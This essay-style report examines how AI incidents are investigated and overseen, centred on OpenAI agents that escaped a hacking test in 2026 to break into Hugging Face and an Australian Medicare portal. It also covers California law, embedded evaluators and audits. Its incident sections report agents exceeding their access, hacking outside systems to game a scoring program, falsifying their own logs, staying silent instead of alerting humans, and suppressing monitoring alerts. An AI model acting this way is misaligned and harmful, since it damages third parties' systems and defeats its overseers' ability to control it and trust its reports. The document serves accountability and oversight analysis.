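In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use only, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July.

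According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about its own network led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies identified the intruder by combining the evidence each held. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

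OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began, but it had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took that server offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

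Fifty-five days passed between the first of these sightings and the discovery on 20 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, and acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This part of the story relies on OpenAI's own account because the outside researchers had agreed not to assess the company's response.

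### The terms of the investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out those terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

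OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. A body deciding on a pause would most need to know about those last two. One badly secured server would hardly justify stopping research everywhere, but a fault in training methods could reappear in the next model.

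METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It could freely describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. This assurance is valuable because readers of a censored report usually can't tell whether the gaps matter.

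They also admit that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with legal powers would not have this worry, because they would not need an invitation. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggests that, after a severe enough incident, the law should make companies accept an investigation like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes.

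Even so, OpenAI cooperated willingly and gave the researchers more than they had first asked for. It let them interview nine of its own researchers and raised their usage limit on its models tenfold so that they could process the records faster. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check what had happened on its network. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers, an arrangement that can let a company keep an expert's findings confidential.

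### How the researchers tested the records for gaps

OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but increased this to three visits because the researchers kept finding that they had too little material.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | About 30% of the relevant activity |
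| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and got the 30% figure in the table.

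For the third visit OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and linked 99 of them to an agent in the new set. If agents outside the set had written 5% of all messages, a random sample would contain no more than one of theirs only about 4% of the time:

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.6% + 3.1% = 3.7%

This fits the researchers' estimate that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages. They estimated that they could read a slightly smaller share of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps.

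A deciding body could use the same method. The method requires two sets of records of the same events, and an outsider has to draw the sample. It worked here because OpenAI had kept both the messages and the transcripts. But the check covered only the main board, and the agents had also communicated elsewhere. The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the confidence in them, since the researchers did not learn until the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records.

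### What the agents did and why

About 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents probably attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking test. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up that check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers.

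The evidence for this comes from the agents' written reasoning. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. These figures are provisional because an AI model classified the reasoning and the researchers had no time to check its work carefully.

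Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and most joined it anyway, though at least one refused. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none alerted anyone. Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own logs.

### What the researchers could not check

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified entries that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out more skilful ones. Agents could also have altered or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator control of the system that held it. The researchers thought this unlikely.

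The records were also far too long for three people to read in six days. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and in one case failed to make clear that an act of deception was malicious. The team could not rule out that the model had lied to them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. With that much time, people could have read more of the evidence.

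The researchers also could not query the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented experiments on whether the model would do something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI says it kept the checkpoints in restricted storage, so a later investigator could still run those experiments if the company agreed.

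The two reports appeared together on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the researchers' is 91. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. An assessor with standing access to OpenAI might have seen the message board in May, when stopping the tests could still have prevented the attack.

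### The Australian Medicare portal

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not notice its intruder. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

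| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were probably responsible | 20 July (9 days later) | 12 August at the latest (54 days) |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

The Australian government caused part of the delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, as Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports.

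OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to give notice even with partial information. His explanation is plausible, but during the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, the agency did not know its portal had a weakness that others might find.

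Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for others. Australia was considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

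### California's reporting duties

California already has such a duty under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

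If the 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. Like the EU's reporting deadlines, the limit runs only from discovery, so it could not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. The law would also have required OpenAI to report only to California, not to the victim.

In any case, the Medicare breach probably falls outside the law. A critical safety incident means one of the following:

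- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of the model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

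Nobody has reported that the Medicare agent did any of these things. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to the third, since agents falsified their records. But they were trying to fool a scoring program, and lawyers could dispute whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe. A law written around catastrophes can therefore miss smaller failures that might give warning of one.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This duty covers models that a company never sells, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is doubtful whether European law covers such models. A deciding body would learn from the summaries how each developer judged the catastrophic risk from its own unreleased models, but the Office does not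 test the models itself.

The law exempts incident reports and summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders can't use those requests to find out whether OpenAI filed anything about the July break-in. From 2027 the Office must publish a yearly account of incidents, but only in anonymous, aggregated form. State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law makes no provision for sending them to an international body. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

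### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His office had announced an investigation in September, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). In October it served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The suit claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim depends on the definition of a critical safety incident.

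Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

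OpenAI's technical report gives some support to the claim that the company could have foreseen trouble, since staff had found agents controlling a server six days before the attack. It is harder to tell what the company's leaders knew. Internal messages and sworn testimony could settle that, and a court can compel both in a lawsuit. But a lawsuit may take years, and the court can keep the most sensitive documents secret.

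Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. According to Lecher, Bonta says OpenAI failed to provide detailed information about dozens of the other incidents. Without those details, the count is a poor measure of danger, because an attack by 700 agents and a brief intrusion by a single agent each count as one incident.

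The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than half what OpenAI was spending every day on its search for incidents. The court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company far more.

The suit could also make companies less candid, because it cites OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. American law partly addresses this problem in aviation by keeping the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although injured people can still sue on other evidence. An AI law could similarly protect a company's reports to investigators while still allowing legal action over its conduct.

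### The scientists' proposal for an incident registry

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set standards for containing such models and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. Companies would report incidents to the body, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

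Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens humanity's existence. The signatories accept part of this, and their letter describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. The disagreement affects how much people can infer about future models from an incident, but it is not a strong reason against recording incidents. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, compared the proposal to air-accident investigation, which has made flying safer largely by studying engineering failures and human mistakes.

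A greater difficulty is that companies can report only the incidents they find, a problem that also affects the European Commission's request for a total. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI firms have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A registry could make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents in a year and finds 80, while another has 200 and finds 40. The registry would show twice as many incidents for the first developer, even though it had half as many.

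The registry could reduce this distortion by requiring each company to report how many agent runs it had searched and how. The registry's staff could then check a random sample of those runs for incidents the company had missed, much as Wijk and colleagues did with messages. To do this, they would need the right to see the transcripts as well as the company's reports.

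## Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in were invited into OpenAI after the attack and stayed for six days. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer, with access close to an employee's. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through its training, read internal test results and talk to staff before anything went wrong. But the evaluators' contracts determine what they see and whom they may tell, and so far the companies have set most of the terms.

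### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first promise of embedded evaluators when he called on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve. They were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day. He said that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

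On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and it covers more companies than the two earlier pledges but commits them to less. Hiring a consultant to read documents for a week would arguably satisfy its wording. All six companies are American, so even full compliance would give a deciding body no evidence about Chinese developers.

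When OpenAI announced its first assessors on 16 November, it linked them to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

By then the two companies had made arrangements with five organisations, one of which, METR, works at both. The other four are Accenture, a large consulting firm; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers; Goodfire, which studies models' internal signals; and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that examines how models behave.

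| Assessor | What it may see | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | None, but free use of models | METR decides; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models and their safeguards, with access whose extent is unclear | Anthropic pays | Reporting standards not settled |
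| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Money or subsidised computing, under OpenAI's general policy | Two public reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal signals, including during training | As for Apollo | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | None, but free use of models | Public, after OpenAI's redactions |
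| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Public report on released models only; full version to a board committee |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. Six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and internal tools there since October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its staff to treat them as colleagues. It withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content.

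Clubic describes three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Only METR has reached the top level, which adds access close to an employee's. However, NPR reported that Accenture's evaluators would also have employee-like access, so it is unclear what access Accenture has.

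OpenAI's arrangements, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower and give each assessor a particular task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

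OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would risk a security breach or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is hard to enforce, because the most alarming facts about a model are often also the most sensitive.

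METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. In October METR had outlined a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

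Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to judge whether OpenAI's own tests would catch deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves these staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a longer assessment in early 2027.

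Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and has some power to act on them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony by committee member Zico Kolter that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. The full findings will therefore reach people who can delay a release at OpenAI, but nobody who could decide on a wider pause.

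### Talking to employees

Access to staff has been the most disputed part of OpenAI's programme. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help an assessor find blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

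The choice of interviewees can determine whether an assessor learns of a problem. In a hypothetical company with 500 research staff, 10 know about a serious problem. If an assessor picks 20 people at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the 10 is about 34%, and with 50 people it is about 65%. If the company picks the 20, the chance can be zero, even if every interviewee answers honestly. This could happen without a manager intending it, because choosing the people who know most about the agreed topic would leave out anyone who was worried about something else.

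OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but Altman had already promised more. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed along with two other safety staff, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to back away from. Korbak had been OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigators, so he knew how such access worked in practice, but he had a dispute with his former employer.

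According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI withhold staff judgements that no test measures.

### First results

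The first published findings from embedded work came from a trial at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but that OpenAI accompanied them on site and did not let their devices leave the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

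Regulators' counts of OpenAI's incidents depend on what this monitoring catches, and the trial showed that outsiders with internal code can test it.

The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it redacted. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

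METR had also tried a comparison across companies earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The exercise showed that one outsider could get similar evidence from four competitors within about a month, with their consent.

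### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

These arrangements differ so much that "independently assessed" conveys little on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a common system. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, along with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information, including model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing, minutes of its decisions and interviews with staff.

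The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would assess the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. This is an advantage over European law, which may not apply to purely internal models. It also goes beyond OpenAI's current programme. As thezvi points out, none of that programme's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

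Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how far a reader can rely on the audit's conclusion. These differ from the access levels in the discussion of AISI, which describe what a tester can see.

| Level | What it requires | Status | What a deciding body could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors examine a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company | Best current practice; proposed minimum for all frontier developers | Whether claims about one model hold up, provided the company's information is right |
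| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers | Whether the company manages its risks as it claims, including those from internal models |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible | Whether a declaration probably omits something important |
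| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Whether a declaration is reliable even if the company had reason to lie |

METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because it covers company practices and lets the evaluators look beyond what management shows them. OpenAI's assessments give deep access to some material, but they are separate and narrow, so it is hard to draw conclusions about the company as a whole.

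To be sure no developer was deceiving it, a deciding body would need AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide, but it would not need that much assurance for every decision. If an AAL-2 audit found that a model could escape its developer's control, the body could take the finding seriously without first ruling out deception, since a company rarely has a reason to invent such a finding about itself. Evidence that a model is safe, or that a developer has stopped training, deserves more suspicion because the company benefits from it. The body could therefore use weaker evidence to start a pause than to end one. But a developer that has fallen behind would gain from a pause on everyone, so the body should still check alarming results.

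Audits also go out of date. An annual audit, like those of company accounts, would be of little use for a company that updates its models every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions change, for instance after a new release or a serious incident. They would combine periodic deep assessments with continuous automated monitoring.

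Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted it. This is a reason to look closely at how the proposal would supervise auditors, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. A non-profit supervisor, with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The supervisor is modelled on the board that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States.

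### Whether a company can choose its own assessor

The main objection to these arrangements is that the company under assessment chooses the assessor, often supplies its resources and can decline to invite it back. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture does not meet this standard, because in December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging report by an evaluator could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

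Anthropic did not respond when NPR asked about this conflict, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address it. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled. It is discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money, and thinks governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for the work. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI's general policy is to compensate outside testers with funding or subsidised computing that never depends on the results. Even under such a policy, an assessor has an interest in getting the next contract.

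Non-profit status does not guarantee independence either. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need developers' fees. But it has disclosed that developers give it free use of their models and access to non-public ones, which gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some of the developers' staff, and some people on its projects have close personal relationships with company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few assessors.

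METR's record offers some reassurance that an assessor will criticise the company that hosts it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its Opus 4.6 model, or a less capable one, could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic could have left out that criticism. Anthropic gave METR wider access five months later.

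A company can influence the outcome without corrupting anyone, simply by choosing between honest assessors. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 20% prior probability and that two firms use different methods. The thorough firm detects danger 80% of the time and the other 30%. Each wrongly raises an alarm about 10% of safe models. The probability of danger after a clean report is:

thorough firm: (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 = 5%

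other firm: (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.86 = 16%

A developer that prefers a quick and friendly process may choose the second firm, and a reader who doesn't know the difference will trust its report too much. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A more direct remedy would be to have someone else assign the assessor. Developers could pay into a common fund whose managers would choose the assessor and set the budget.

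Control over time and access may matter more than money. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five working days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio got four, although the voluntary standard it follows says that an evaluation often needs at least 20. Even an independently funded assessor would have little to report after four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have "all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

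Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the contracts support much of its criticism. The assessments can still be useful. An assessor that can name the requests a company refused, as Transluce can, at least lets readers know what evidence it asked for and did not get.

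### Reporting to an international body

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator. An embedded evaluator who reported to a deciding body would be more like a bank examiner, but the contracts would have to change first.

Each contract would need to name the body as a recipient of the full report. The nearest existing provision is Transluce's right to send its unredacted findings to OpenAI's board committee. A similar clause could give the body access to material withheld from the public, including results on internal models and statements from staff that the company refuses to confirm. The arrangement would also need to cover several companies. METR's team at Anthropic works separately from METR's other researchers to protect trade secrets, which makes it harder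 for anyone to notice the same dangerous behaviour at two developers. A body that received both reports could compare them.

The evaluators would also need a duty to report. METR has a right to publish its findings about Anthropic, but it can still choose to wait, or to settle a concern privately with the company. The duty could apply when a model crosses an agreed threshold, when the developer refuses important access or when the evaluator finds that a declaration was false. It would also help if the evaluator had to send a regular statement, for example every month, even when there was nothing to report, because a missing statement would then be a warning. The contract would have to prevent the developer from ending the arrangement in response to a report.

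Security would be harder to arrange. AI companies already fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and an international body might employ people from competing countries. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and they later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The body's staff could read reports on the developer's premises, on devices that stay there, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. The body would still need to vet them. National governments normally grant security clearances, so if the body relied on American clearances, the United States could decide who saw the evidence. An agreement could instead let the developer's home state reject individuals but require it to accept someone from a list by a deadline.

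The home state could forbid an evaluator's report even if the developer was willing and the evaluator had clearance. The White House's request that companies delay AISI's access to new models showed how quickly a government could interrupt an arrangement between a company and a foreign tester. A private contract would not override American law, so the United States would have to authorise the reports in advance. It might accept a short, fixed message more readily than a transfer of files. The message could state that a threshold had been crossed, or that the company had refused access, without explaining how the model worked. The body could then request the evidence under whatever procedure the states had agreed. The United States would probably insist that evaluators inside Chinese companies send the same messages, and China would first have to admit those evaluators.

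## Whistleblowers and the channels open to them

Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing or danger. Unlike evaluators inside a company, they do not depend on the access it grants them, but they may lose their jobs. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

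### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni says he also worked on the company's inquiry into it. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower development, along with more than a thousand employees of AI companies.

OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, says the company suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report.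 Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and all three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

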